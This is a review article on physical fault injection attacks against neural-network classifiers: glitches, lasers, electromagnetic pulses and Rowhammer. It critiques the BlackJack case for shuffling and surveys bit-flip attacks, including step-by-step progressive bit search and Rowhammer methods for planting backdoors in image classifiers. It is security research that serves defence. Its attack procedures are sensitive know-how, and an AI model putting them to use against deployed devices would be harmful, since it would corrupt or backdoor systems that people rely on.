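# Fault injection attacks on neural-network classifiers: fault detection, shuffling and the number of faults an attacker needs

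## Fault attacks on classifiers and the argument for shuffling

In a fault injection attack, an attacker deliberately disturbs a chip, for example with a laser or a brief drop in supply voltage, to make it compute or store something wrong. Researchers first used these attacks against devices that hold secret keys, and later against neural networks, mainly classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker usually wants the classifier to give a wrong label, such as "legitimate" for a fraudulent card payment. Small devices are the natural target because a stranger can often get hold of one.

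A designer can defend against fault attacks by adding checks that detect faults. Another option is shuffling, in which the device runs the same operations in a new random order at each inference (one run of the network on one input), so the attacker no longer knows when to inject a fault. The best-known argument for shuffling is in *BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a hardware design of the same name. The argument also relies on detection, because an attacker who cannot target a particular operation must inject more faults, and a detector is more likely to notice many faults than few.

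Fault attacks come from cryptography. In 1997 Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that faults could break a common implementation of the RSA signature scheme. One correct and one faulty signature were enough to break it, according to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026). Also in 1997, Biham and Shamir published differential fault analysis, which compares correct and faulty outputs of a cipher to narrow down its key. *DeepBaR* (2024) dates the first proposal for a fault attack on a neural network to 2017 and the first practical attack to 2018.

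### One image through a small classifier

*Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on a network that sorts greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 pixels by 28, into ten classes. The network runs on a 32-bit microcontroller, a cheap computer on a single chip. It has 70,914 parameters, and nearly all of them are weights, the learned numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. Such a chip stores the weights in Flash, a memory that keeps its contents without power, and working values in SRAM, which the processor constantly overwrites.

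The image starts out in SRAM. Two convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across it, and after each layer a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two block. Two dense layers follow, in which every neuron takes in all the outputs of the layer before. The arithmetic of one neuron is

a = σ(θ₀x₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁ + b)

where the x are the inputs, the θ the weights, b a learned constant called the bias, and σ the activation function. The usual choice for σ is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. The last layer produces ten scores, one per class. Softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one,

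softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

and argmax picks the class with the highest value. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so argmax gives the same label without it, and some implementations leave it out.

The processor does all this in loops that load a weight, load an input, multiply, add, check whether the loop has finished and jump back. A fault can occur at any of these steps. It can change a pixel before the first layer, a weight on its way from Flash, or a sum in SRAM. It can also disrupt the program's execution. In the network of Gaine and colleagues, skipping one branch instruction ends the loop over the kernels early, so the remaining kernels never run. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) used a laser to skip a jump inside ReLU, which made the neuron's output zero whatever its input. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, disturbed the final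 argmax step with a single clock glitch. They call the result targeted misclassification, though Hommes and colleagues point out that the target in that case is the class the attacker steers the network away from.

Researchers disagree about which of these places is worth attacking. Breier and colleagues saw little point in faulting the input, since anyone close enough to use a laser could more easily alter the picture itself. They considered the output layer the most rewarding target, but their own faults in softmax produced either no output or invalid values. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) disagreed about the input in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*. Many devices capture the picture with their own camera, so the attacker cannot supply one, and in software they found pictures whose label changed when they flipped one bit of one pixel. They also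 observed that inference time varies, which makes a fault near the end of the network hard to time even on a device that does not shuffle.

### Ways of injecting a fault

The surveys *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) and *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compare the methods. The prices below are rough estimates by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | What it can single out | Equipment, US dollars | Access |
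|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | A moment; the disturbance reaches the whole chip | 50 to 600 | Wires to the supply line or to an external clock |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A moment and a region of the chip | 4,000 to over 10,000 | A coil close to the chip, which can stay in its package |
| Laser | A moment and, at best, a single bit | 500 to over 50,000 | An opened package |
| Rowhammer | Bits in DRAM, next to rows the attacker can read | An ordinary computer | The ability to run code on the machine |

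Voltage and clock glitches both exploit the time that signals inside a chip need to settle before the next tick of the clock. A dip in voltage slows the signals and an extra tick shortens the time they have, so either can make the chip store a wrong value. Clock glitches need an external clock, so they don't work on a chip that generates its own. Breier and Hou describe an attack that needed no wires, called CLKSCREW, which used a phone's own power-management software to push the processor beyond its limits.

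An electromagnetic pulse induces currents in a small part of the chip. It is cheaper than a laser, and its main advantage is that it works through the package, as *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) explains, though opening the package makes it more precise. Laser light creates a current directly in the transistors it strikes, but the attacker has to expose the silicon first, usually from the back, and may destroy the chip in doing so. Testing laboratories still treat the laser as the standard tool because they want to know what the best-equipped attacker could do.

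Liu and colleagues also collect success rates of 1.4 percent for glitches, about 2 percent for electromagnetic pulses and close to 100 percent for lasers. Each figure comes from a single source, so the differences between them may not be reliable. An attack with a low success rate can still be practical if the attacker can repeat it quickly. In their example, an attack that works once in a thousand tries, at a thousand tries a minute, succeeds sooner than one that works once in a hundred tries, at ten a minute. This assumes that the attacker can fail hundreds of times without consequences, which a detector should prevent.

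Rowhammer is an attack on DRAM, the main memory of phones and larger computers, that a program can carry out without anyone touching the machine. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge, and reading the same row repeatedly makes charge leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The small microcontroller in the example above keeps its weights in Flash and its working values in SRAM, so Rowhammer results do not apply to it directly.

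### What one fault does, and how long it lasts

A fault model describes what one fault does. On microcontrollers, the usual model is the instruction skip, in which the processor behaves as if one instruction were missing. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) lists clock glitches, voltage glitches and lasers among its causes. A laser can cause a skip by changing bits in the instruction's code, which turns it into another instruction or into one that does nothing. *Experimental Analysis of the Electromagnetic Instruction Skip Fault Model* reports pulses that skipped several instructions in a row, so the number of faults can depend on whether one counts pulses or skipped instructions.

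Other faults corrupt a value. The weakest assumption is that some byte changes to a random value. The strongest is that the attacker can flip a bit of their choice, which *SNIFF* (2020) ranks as the most advanced fault type. Faults that can only set a bit to 1, or only to 0, fall between these two, because they have no effect when the bit already has that value.

According to Breier and Hou, most fault attacks on neural networks assume chosen bit flips, but physical experiments differ. The overview by Hommes and colleagues lists 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks. Six skip instructions, six change data in a way the attacker can control, four change data without such control, and the overview gives no effect for the remaining one. A fault count from one of these settings may not mean much in another.

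How long the fault lasts matters even more for shuffling. A transient fault affects one computation and leaves memory unchanged, while a persistent fault stays in memory and affects every later computation until the device reloads the data. An instruction skip is normally transient, since the processor executes the instruction as usual the next time. A flipped bit in a stored weight is persistent, but a weight can also be faulted transiently. When Dumont and colleagues aimed a laser at a microcontroller's Flash during a read, they could turn a chosen bit of the fetched word into a 1 while the stored copy stayed intact. An attacker using this method has to time the laser to the right read.

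Persistent faults spare the attacker much of that burden. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) demonstrates this with single electromagnetic pulses fired at a USB stick that runs neural networks for a host computer. The researchers tested three image classifiers, with 256 pulses for each combination of network and timing, and had the network label 512 images in each trial. Some pulses corrupted a single result, and the next run on the same image was correct. In 18 to 31 percent of trials, depending on network and timing, accuracy fell from above 70 percent to below 5 percent and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. They had picked a spot on the chip where faults were frequent, so these rates do not apply to a randomly placed pulse. The researchers could not tell whether the damage was in the weights, the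 compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings.

Pulses that arrived before inference began caused the same collapse at similar rates. The network was not yet computing anything, so reordering its operations could not have protected it. Shuffling also does not stop an attacker who can flip stored bits from targeting a weight, because it changes when the device uses the weight but not its address in memory.

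### The BlackJack argument

Ganesan and colleagues mainly address the theft of a network's weights, which an attacker can work out from information that leaks through a device's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing (a side channel). The power attack needs many recordings in which the same operation happens at the same point, and shuffling disrupts that alignment. BlackJack uses a small hardware unit to supply the random order, because shuffling in software can leak the order. The later *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tries to stop that leak with a safer software method.

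The BlackJack paper discusses fault injection in one paragraph near the end, among further uses for the hardware.

1. Lasers can force a neural network on a real device into errors.
2. Techniques for detecting faults exist, but they are costly and imperfect.
3. An attacker who wants to escape detection therefore injects as few faults as possible.
4. Few faults can suffice, as few as four, but only if the attacker knows the whole model and can work out exactly where to put them.
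5. Shuffling the order of operations hides the place.
6. The attacker must then inject many more faults, and so becomes much more likely to trigger the detector.

This chain ends with a blind attacker, who can inject faults but does not know which operation each will hit. Ganesan and colleagues did not test that situation. They measured side-channel leakage and the overhead of shuffling but injected no faults, and their design has no fault detector. Their argument supports the claim that, on a device that also has a detector, shuffling should raise the risk for an attacker who depends on timing. This is weaker than the claim in their introduction that BlackJack can "thwart" fault injection attacks.

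Showing that lasers can force errors requires physical experiments. The 2018 work that Ganesan and colleagues cite used a laser on single activation functions in tiny networks with random weights, but its figures for a full classifier come from simulation. The claim about detectors needs measurements of their overhead and detection rates (the share of injected faults that a defence detects). One of the two works cited for that claim checks a network with hash signatures while it runs. According to Liu and colleagues, the other, by Given-Wilson and colleagues, alters a program's binary code to find places where a fault would help an attacker, so it is not a run-time detector. The claim that attackers keep their faults few holds only where a detector gives them a reason to.

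The figure of four faults comes from simulations that flip chosen bits in stored weights. An attacker in those simulations must know the bits' addresses in memory, whereas shuffling hides when each operation runs. The argument for shuffling doesn't address this difference, which seems to be its weakest point. Glitch experiments are better evidence of how much hiding the timing helps, because they show what happens when a glitch hits one instruction and not its neighbour. Experiments on shuffled networks can show whether the order stays secret. The number of extra faults an attacker needs without knowing the order can first be calculated, though the answer depends heavily on the fault model. Trials with repeated glitches on protected commercial chips can then show whether an attacker gets that many attempts.

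## Simulations of chosen bit flips in stored weights

The idea that a few faults can ruin a classifier comes from simulations. A researcher loads a trained network, flips a few bits in its weights and counts how many test images it still labels correctly. These simulations assume conditions close to the best an attacker could have, because the attacker can flip any bit and every flip persists.

### How far one bit can move a weight

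Small devices often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which takes a quarter of the memory of the usual 32-bit format. Engineers call this quantization. Each layer gets a step size Δ that makes its largest weight 127 steps. The eight bits b₇ to b₀ of a weight w then stand for

w/Δ = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

A weight of 5 steps has the bits 00000101. If the lowest bit flips, the weight becomes 4 and the network hardly changes. The top bit counts for −128, so if it flips, the weight becomes −123. The weight then has the wrong sign and is almost as large in magnitude as any in its layer. This is a change of 128 steps, the most a single flip can cause.

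Floating-point weights have no such ceiling. The 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping one of the digit bits can change it to 0.15625828. Flipping the top exponent bit has a much larger effect. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so −3 is stored as 124, and the flip adds another 128. The weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a number with 38 digits. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, so the same flip can enlarge nearly every weight in a typical network in this way.

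Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with floating-point weights, trying every bit in the eight smallest networks and a selection in the others. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. In most of the networks, 40 to 50 percent of the parameters were vulnerable.

Only half the weights are vulnerable, probably because of the activation function. A huge positive weight produces a huge output, which overwhelms the other values in later layers. A huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network loses only one neuron. When the researchers switched one small network to an activation function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50 to 99 percent. Capping the activations at 6 cut the share from 47 to 3 percent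 in another network, and storing the weights in fewer bits cut it to 1 or 2 percent in a network that reads handwritten digits.

How much an attacker gains by knowing which bits to flip therefore depends on the number format. In ResNet50, a common image classifier, flipping the top exponent bit did serious harm in 48 percent of the weights that Hong and colleagues sampled. One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, so flipping a random bit should do this kind of damage about once in 67 tries. An attacker who flips bits at random can expect to succeed against a floating-point network after several dozen flips, but an 8-bit network is much harder to break this way.

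### Searching for the most damaging bits

Rakin, He and Fan attacked 8-bit networks in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), and most later work builds on their method, progressive bit search. The method uses a loss that grows as the network's outputs move away from those of the undamaged network, so the attacker needs some sample images but no correct labels. The gradient of this loss with respect to a bit estimates how fast the loss would rise if the bit went from 0 towards 1.

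1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the gradient for every bit of every weight.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, positive or negative. Flip it if that should raise the loss, which means a 0 with a positive gradient or a 1 with a negative one.
3. Run the network again, record the loss and put the bit back.
4. Once every layer has had its turn, go to the layer where the recorded loss was highest and flip its bit again, this time without putting it back.
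5. Repeat with the damaged network until its accuracy is low enough.

The formula for w always gives the top bit the largest gradient within a weight, so the search mostly determines which weights to attack. The trial run in step 3 matters because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and moving a weight by 128 steps is a large change. The search also picks one bit at a time and rarely reverses an earlier choice, so a smaller set of flips might do the same damage. Its counts are therefore upper limits on the number of flips a perfectly informed attacker needs.

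Rakin and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing is right 0.1 percent of the time. The flip counts below are medians of five runs, each of which ended when accuracy fell below 0.2 percent.

| Network, 8-bit weights | Bits in the weights | Accuracy before, percent | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488,806,720 | 56.1 | 17 |
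| ResNet-18 | 93,516,096 | 69.5 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174,381,376 | 73.1 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204,456,256 | 75.8 | 11 |

In the paper's best-known result, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent. The 69.8 percent is the accuracy of the floating-point version; the 8-bit network started slightly lower, as in the table. Flipping 100 random bits in the same 8-bit network reduced its accuracy by less than 1 percent.

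This contrast is the clearest measure of how much an attacker gains by knowing which bits to flip. One bit in eight is a top bit, so about a dozen of the 100 random flips should have hit top bits. That is nearly as many flips as the search needed in total, yet they did almost no damage. The damage therefore depends on which weights are hit as well as which bit within them. The layer can matter too. In VGG16, another classifier, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on a ten-class task to the level of guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85 percent.

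The experiment stopped at 100 flips, though, so it gives only a lower bound on how many random flips would have the same effect as 13 chosen ones.

Program code tolerates random changes about as well as 8-bit weights do. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library, one at a time, while ResNet-50 ran on top of it. Only 85 of these changes lowered accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. Their defence builds on this result by inserting dummy operations that shift the vulnerable bits to unpredictable addresses, so that a chosen flip lands somewhere random. This is closer to the defence needed against attacks on stored weights than shuffling is, because shuffling leaves the weights where they are.

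An attacker needs to know most of the model, but not all of it. Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows all of the weights, and the BlackJack argument rests on the same assumption. Someone who steals weights through a side channel usually recovers only part of them. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, found that progressive bit search failed when the attacker had 80 percent of the weights. They then tried a cruder method that needs no gradients. It fills in the missing bits so that the unknown weights are close to zero, finds the kernels with the largest weights and flips the top bit of the largest weight in them. With 80 percent of the weights, 20 such flips reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy from 70 percent to 9 percent. With 60 percent of the weights, accuracy fell only to 50 percent.

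### Where the figure of four faults comes from

Ganesan and colleagues cite *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (Ghavami, Movi and colleagues, 2021) for the figure of four faults, but that paper contains no attack with four faults. It simulates bit flips in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a wrong label. The flips remove most of that resistance and lower accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. The attack used 30, 49, 71 and 101 flips in the four networks tested, and the attacker still has to alter the image afterwards.

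The number four does appear in *BDFA*, another paper from the same group (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021). Ganesan and colleagues probably swapped the two papers, which are next to each other in their reference list. They cite *BDFA* one sentence earlier, for the point that attackers should inject few faults.

The B in *BDFA* stands for "blind", but in a different sense from the BlackJack argument. The attacker here knows the whole network, including every weight, and lacks only images to run the search on. BDFA makes substitute images from random noise. It gives each noise image a random label, then adjusts the images until the network assigns those labels and its internal values have the same averages and variances as during training. Many networks store these statistics in their normalization layers. Progressive bit search then runs on the artificial images.

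On a task with 100 classes, four bit flips cut ResNet50's accuracy from 75.96 percent to an average of 13.94 percent over five runs. Accuracy fell below 9 percent in four of the runs, so it must have stayed much higher in the fifth. This was the most favourable case for the attacker. On the same task, it took nine flips to bring VGG16's accuracy below 30 percent in every run, and on an easier task with ten classes, its accuracy was still 24 percent after 30 flips.

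Even with the right reference, the figure fits the BlackJack argument poorly. It describes average accuracy over a whole test set, whereas the attacker in the BlackJack example wants one fraudulent payment to pass as legitimate. That could take fewer faults or more, and the *BDFA* experiments did not measure how many. An owner would also probably notice a network that gets six images in seven wrong, even without a fault detector, but in the argument the attacker keeps the faults few to stay unnoticed.

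The four flips are also persistent, whereas a laser fault in a computation is usually transient. The difference can be large in a convolutional layer, which reuses each weight many times. A kernel of three by three weights has 676 positions on an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If the processor loads the weight afresh at each position, one flipped bit in memory has the same effect as 676 transient faults, one at each load. A count of four flips in memory is therefore a poor guide to how many laser shots an attacker would need.

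### Chosen flips in real memory

Most of the physical work on chosen flips uses Rowhammer, which gives the attacker much less freedom than a simulation does. Only some memory cells flip, they tend to flip in one direction, and the pattern differs from one memory module to the next. The attacker therefore has to map the machine's weak cells and get the operating system to put the right part of the model on them before the hammering begins. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes flips so sparse that the researchers planned for only one in each 4,096-byte page of memory.

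Since then, the usual goal has shifted from ruining a network to planting a backdoor. A network with a backdoor labels ordinary images correctly but assigns any image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has chosen. This targeted misclassification towards a class is much harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy. The number of flips needed in simulation has dropped quickly. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ResNet-20, a small network, a method from 2020 needed 84 flips and one from 2021 needed 12. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that needs only one flip in floating-point networks. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports the same for quantized networks, where the trigger worked 98.9 percent of the time on average.

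These counts include only the flips the attacker wants. Hammering also flips other weak cells nearby, and Roy and colleagues measured the effect using three ordinary memory modules. They ran the *Don't Knock!* method on an 8-bit VGG16. On one module, the method planned one flip in each of 112 pages, but hammering caused 3,409 flips. The trigger worked only 63 percent of the time, though accuracy on ordinary images held up.

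With ResNet-20, OneFlip did reasonably well on the module with the fewest weak cells, but on the module with the most, its trigger worked 67 percent of the time and accuracy fell from 90 percent to 64 percent. With VGG16, accuracy fell from 93 percent to between 53 and 75 percent, depending on the module. Roy and colleagues ran these tests to show the advantage of their own attack, so OneFlip might have performed better if its inventors had run them. But the unwanted flips are caused by the memory, so they would affect any attack of this kind.

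ROBBIN, the attack by Roy and colleagues, starts from the map of weak cells and searches for an arrangement in which all the flips, including unintended ones, together produce a backdoor. The trigger worked about 90 percent of the time on all three modules. In 8-bit networks the attack needed between 70 and 434 flips, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about five percentage points in ResNet-20 and two in VGG16.

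The 90 percent figure overstates what the flips achieve. The trigger covers about a tenth of the image, and in ResNet-20 it fooled the undamaged network 49 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the number format, so the flips account only for the difference. The result is still good evidence that someone who can run a program on the same machine can plant a working backdoor in real memory. It also shows that the number of physical flips can be a hundred times the number in a simulation, so a checksum on the weights has far more changes to detect. Reloading the model from disk removes the flips without trace.

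Until 2025 researchers had shown such attacks only on networks that run on a computer's main processor, while most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) made the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight flips in the parts of the memory they hammered, but a single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percent in five well-known image classifiers.

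The memory's error correction was off in that experiment, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on as the main defence. It can repair one flipped bit in a block, which the researchers take to be 16 bytes, and detect two. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, have since shown that this defence is not enough. With error correction off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With it on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and also took control of the machine.

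Error correction remains a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to alter a few weights unnoticed. Getting past it takes three flips in the same block, and the researchers found only two such triples across the four cards, compared with 387 pairs. A pair shuts the card down, and the owner then has to reload the model. But an attacker who has taken control of the machine can rewrite the weights directly and does not need to choose bits.

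Many laptops and smaller computers have no separate graphics card, and their GPU shares the main memory with the processor. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) exploited this shared memory to plant backdoors in networks running on such a GPU, by hammering from the main processor. Across three networks in two number formats, the trigger worked 88.9 percent of the time and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3 percent. The attack depends on timing, and it makes the strong assumption that the attacker can watch the victim's program and pause it at two points. But both points come before inference begins, so shuffling would not interfere with the attack.

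## Laser experiments on microcontrollers

Laser faults are usually transient, so an attacker has to fire at the right moment, and shuffling could make that moment hard to find. Researchers have used lasers on neural networks mainly to skip instructions in activation functions and to change weights while the chip reads them. Both kinds of experiment used opened chips, and the chip sent the signal that triggered the laser.

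### Skipping an instruction in an activation function

*DeepLaser* described the first physical fault attack on a neural network. Breier and colleagues opened the package of an ATmega328P, the 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino Uno hobby board, to expose the back of the silicon, and ran small networks on the chip. Each network had 19 inputs, a hidden layer of 12 neurons and 10 outputs. The hidden layer used ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, and the output layer used softmax. The weights were random, so a misclassification in these tests means only that the output changed to another class.

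The researchers could time the laser shot easily because they controlled the program. They added code that raised the voltage on one of the chip's pins around the activation function, which started the laser's timer. They fired once per run of the function, varying the delay until they had targeted every instruction. Some functions took more than 2,000 instructions. Whenever the predicted class changed, the researchers worked out which instruction the chip had been executing. The laser also had to hit the right place, since only about 1/2,500 of the chip's surface was sensitive to it.

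A program computes ReLU as a choice between two cases:

1. Compare the neuron's sum with zero. If it is not positive, go to step 4.
2. Copy the sum to the output.
3. Jump past step 4.
4. Write zero to the output.

The laser made the processor skip the jump in step 3. The processor then continued to step 4 and replaced the correct output with zero. If the sum is negative, the output is zero anyway, so the fault changes nothing.

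Sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1:

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

tanh(x) = 2 / (1 + exp(−2x)) − 1

The formulas for sigmoid and tanh both contain a minus sign inside the exponential, which the processor needs an instruction to apply. If the processor skips that instruction, sigmoid becomes 1 / (1 + exp(x)), which equals 1 − sigmoid(x). A correct output y therefore turns into 1 − y, so 0.95 becomes 0.05. The same fault turns a tanh output y into −y. Outputs near either end of a function's range change most, while a sigmoid output of 0.5 does not change. Different compiler versions translated the minus sign into different instructions, but the laser could make the processor skip either one.

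The faults in softmax never gave a valid output, so the researchers could not work out what the laser had done. One possible explanation is that exponentials grow so quickly that a corrupted value can easily exceed the largest number the chip can store, and the division that follows then has no valid result. The failure of the laser attack is weak evidence that softmax is safe, and later attacks with clock glitches succeeded against it.

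Breier and colleagues also calculated the effect of flipping a chosen bit just before softmax. Flipping one exponent bit of an output neuron's value would raise it from 2.43 to 622.08, and the network would then output that neuron's class. This would be a targeted misclassification, but they did not try it on the chip.

### Random faults in simulated networks

Breier and colleagues faulted only one activation function at a time on the chip. They used simulation to estimate how many faults an attacker would need against a useful network. They trained 24 networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the networks labelled between 96.6 and 98.3 percent of the test images correctly. Each network had three hidden layers of 500 neurons and a fourth, with 15 to 80 neurons, that used the activation function under attack.

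The simulated attacker does not know the weights, so they fault random neurons in the fourth hidden layer, where the effect on the output should be greatest. Breier and colleagues thought this realistic because a side channel reveals the type of activation function more easily than the weights. They concluded that, to succeed more than half the time, an attacker must fault at least half of the layer's neurons if the layer uses sigmoid or tanh, and at least three quarters if it uses ReLU.

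| Neurons in the layer | Faults for sigmoid or tanh | Faults for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 |

The numbers for 80 neurons are extrapolations. The published curves cover only 5 and 15 faults, on 800 random inputs. With a fixed number of faults, the success rate fell as the layer grew.

Breier and colleagues do not explain why ReLU needs more faults, but a rough calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the correct class's score leads a rival's by m, and all n neurons contribute equally to that lead. A fault in a tanh neuron reverses its contribution, so k faults leave a lead of m(1 − 2k/n), which reaches zero when half the neurons are faulty. Sigmoid behaves the same way, because its output flips around a midpoint. A fault in a ReLU neuron only removes its contribution, so k faults leave a lead of m(1 − k/n), which stays positive until every neuron is faulty. Real neurons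 contribute unequally, so random faults will sometimes hit the important ones early, and the ReLU threshold should lie somewhere between half the neurons and all of them.

Some faults in a ReLU layer hit neurons that are already at zero because the current input does not activate them. In the book chapter *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues explain that these faults have no effect, which they describe as partial fault tolerance.

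*Security Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Laser Fault Injection* (Hou, Breier and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by largely the same group, compared several ways of choosing where to inject faults. According to the 2021 overview by Dumont and colleagues, the attack needed faults in up to 40 percent of the neurons to cause misclassification half the time. That would be 8 faults in a layer of 20 neurons and 32 in a layer of 80. The overview gives no separate figure for ReLU, and 40 percent is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of three quarters unless the attacker chose the neurons better. The overview also mentions a strategy that uses a single fault, but one that works may not exist for a given input.

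*Physical Security of Deep Learning on Edge Devices* (2021) adds an attacker who finds effective places for faults with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. The researchers describe these attacks as the most efficient they found. Knowledge of the network therefore reduces the number of faults an attacker needs, as it also does when the attacker chooses which bits to flip in stored weights.

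The simulated attacker behind these counts does not know which neurons matter, but every fault still hits exactly the right instruction. The counts therefore do not show how many faults a fully blind attacker would need. Shuffling the order of the neurons in the layer would not hinder the simulated attacker, who already chooses neurons at random, as long as the activation functions still ran at predictable moments.

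An attacker who doesn't know when to fire needs far more shots. If a sigmoid takes 2,000 instructions and only skipping the minus sign is useful, a shot at a random point in the function will hit it about once in 2,000 tries. The figure of 10 faults for a layer of 20 neurons therefore applies only to an attacker who already knows the timing. Hommes and colleagues write that the attack needs 5 to 15 faults. Their passage covers laser experiments and does not mention the simulation, although nobody in *DeepLaser* fired that many shots into a working classifier.

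### Setting bits in weights as the chip reads them

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) later attacked trained classifiers on a 32-bit microcontroller in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*. The chip had a Cortex-M3 processor and 128 kilobytes of Flash. They milled away its package and ran networks with 8-bit weights on it. The chip reads a memory cell by measuring a current, and the laser increases that current until the chip reads a stored 0 as a 1. The laser cannot make it read a stored 1 as a 0. The stored weights don't change, so the attacker has to fire the laser again at every inference.

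The slides *Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) show how setting a single bit to 1 affects a weight stored as the integer 32, or 00100000 in binary. Setting the top bit changed the weight to −96, setting the next bit changed it to 96, and setting the lowest bit changed it only to 33. Setting the third bit from the top had no effect because it was already 1. Negative weights already have a 1 in the top position, so a laser aimed at top bits changes only weights that are positive or zero.

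The memory layout restricts the attacker further. The chip reads four weights at a time as one 32-bit word, and the laser's position along one axis determines which of those bits it affects. Moving the laser along the other axis doesn't change the bit. A stationary laser can therefore reach only one bit position in a quarter of the weights. The researchers' equipment had a second laser spot, which extended this to half of the weights.

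The first target was a network that sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements. The version on the slides has a hidden layer with ten neurons and 40 weights. The laser fired at all 40 weight loads, but in the most harmful position it changed only five bits. This is about the number expected from the layout, since ten weights were within reach and perhaps half of them already had a 1 in that position. The five changes cut accuracy from 93 to 30 percent, roughly the level of guessing.

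The attack used 40 laser shots and produced five wrong values. This difference matters for the claim that more faults make detection more likely, because a check on the weights would have had only five errors to detect, while a light sensor would have had 40 flashes.

The second network classifies MNIST digits but is much smaller than the ones in *DeepLaser*. The researchers compressed each image to 50 numbers, which feed a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The network has 620 parameters and labels 92 percent of the test images correctly. The laser again fired at every weight load, which must have taken several hundred shots per image. The largest loss of accuracy was 65.5 percent, with 25 bits changed. In some positions the faults slightly improved accuracy.

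To get by with fewer shots, Dumont and colleagues adapted progressive bit search to what the laser could do:

1. Choose one of the four weight columns and one of the eight bit positions, since the laser can serve only one such combination at a time.
2. Rank the bits by the gradient of the loss, and discard those that are already 1 or out of the laser's reach.
3. Set the best remaining bit in the simulated network and repeat, up to a budget of 20 bits.
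4. Do the same for every other combination, and keep the one that lowers accuracy most.

The search picked the top bits of the second weight column. The researchers then fired the laser only when the chip read one of the selected weights. Five changed bits, 0.1 percent of all the bits in the network, reduced accuracy from 92 to 39 percent. Ten reduced it to 25 percent, and further faults did not reduce it any more. Accuracy on the chip closely followed the simulation but was slightly lower, possibly because the laser spot also touched neighbouring memory cells. Each figure comes from 100 inferences, so it could be off by several percentage points.

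This experiment is the best physical support for the idea that a few well-chosen faults can ruin a classifier. All the network's layers are dense, so the chip reads each weight once per inference, and one laser shot has the same effect as one bit flip in memory. This would not hold in a convolutional layer. Tiny networks may also be unusually fragile, because each weight accounts for so much of the output. The researchers expect the attack to work on larger networks and see the chip's complexity as the real limit, since an attacker must first map how its Flash memory is organised.

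The two experiments with digits give a rough idea of what shuffling might achieve. If the device read its weights in a random order, the attacker could still aim at the top bits but would not know when the sensitive weights were being loaded. They could instead fire at every load, as in the experiment without selection. If the 65.5 percent loss in that experiment means percentage points, accuracy fell to 26.5 percent, almost the same as with ten chosen bits. The attack without selection produced 25 wrong values instead of 10, but it took several hundred shots instead of 10.

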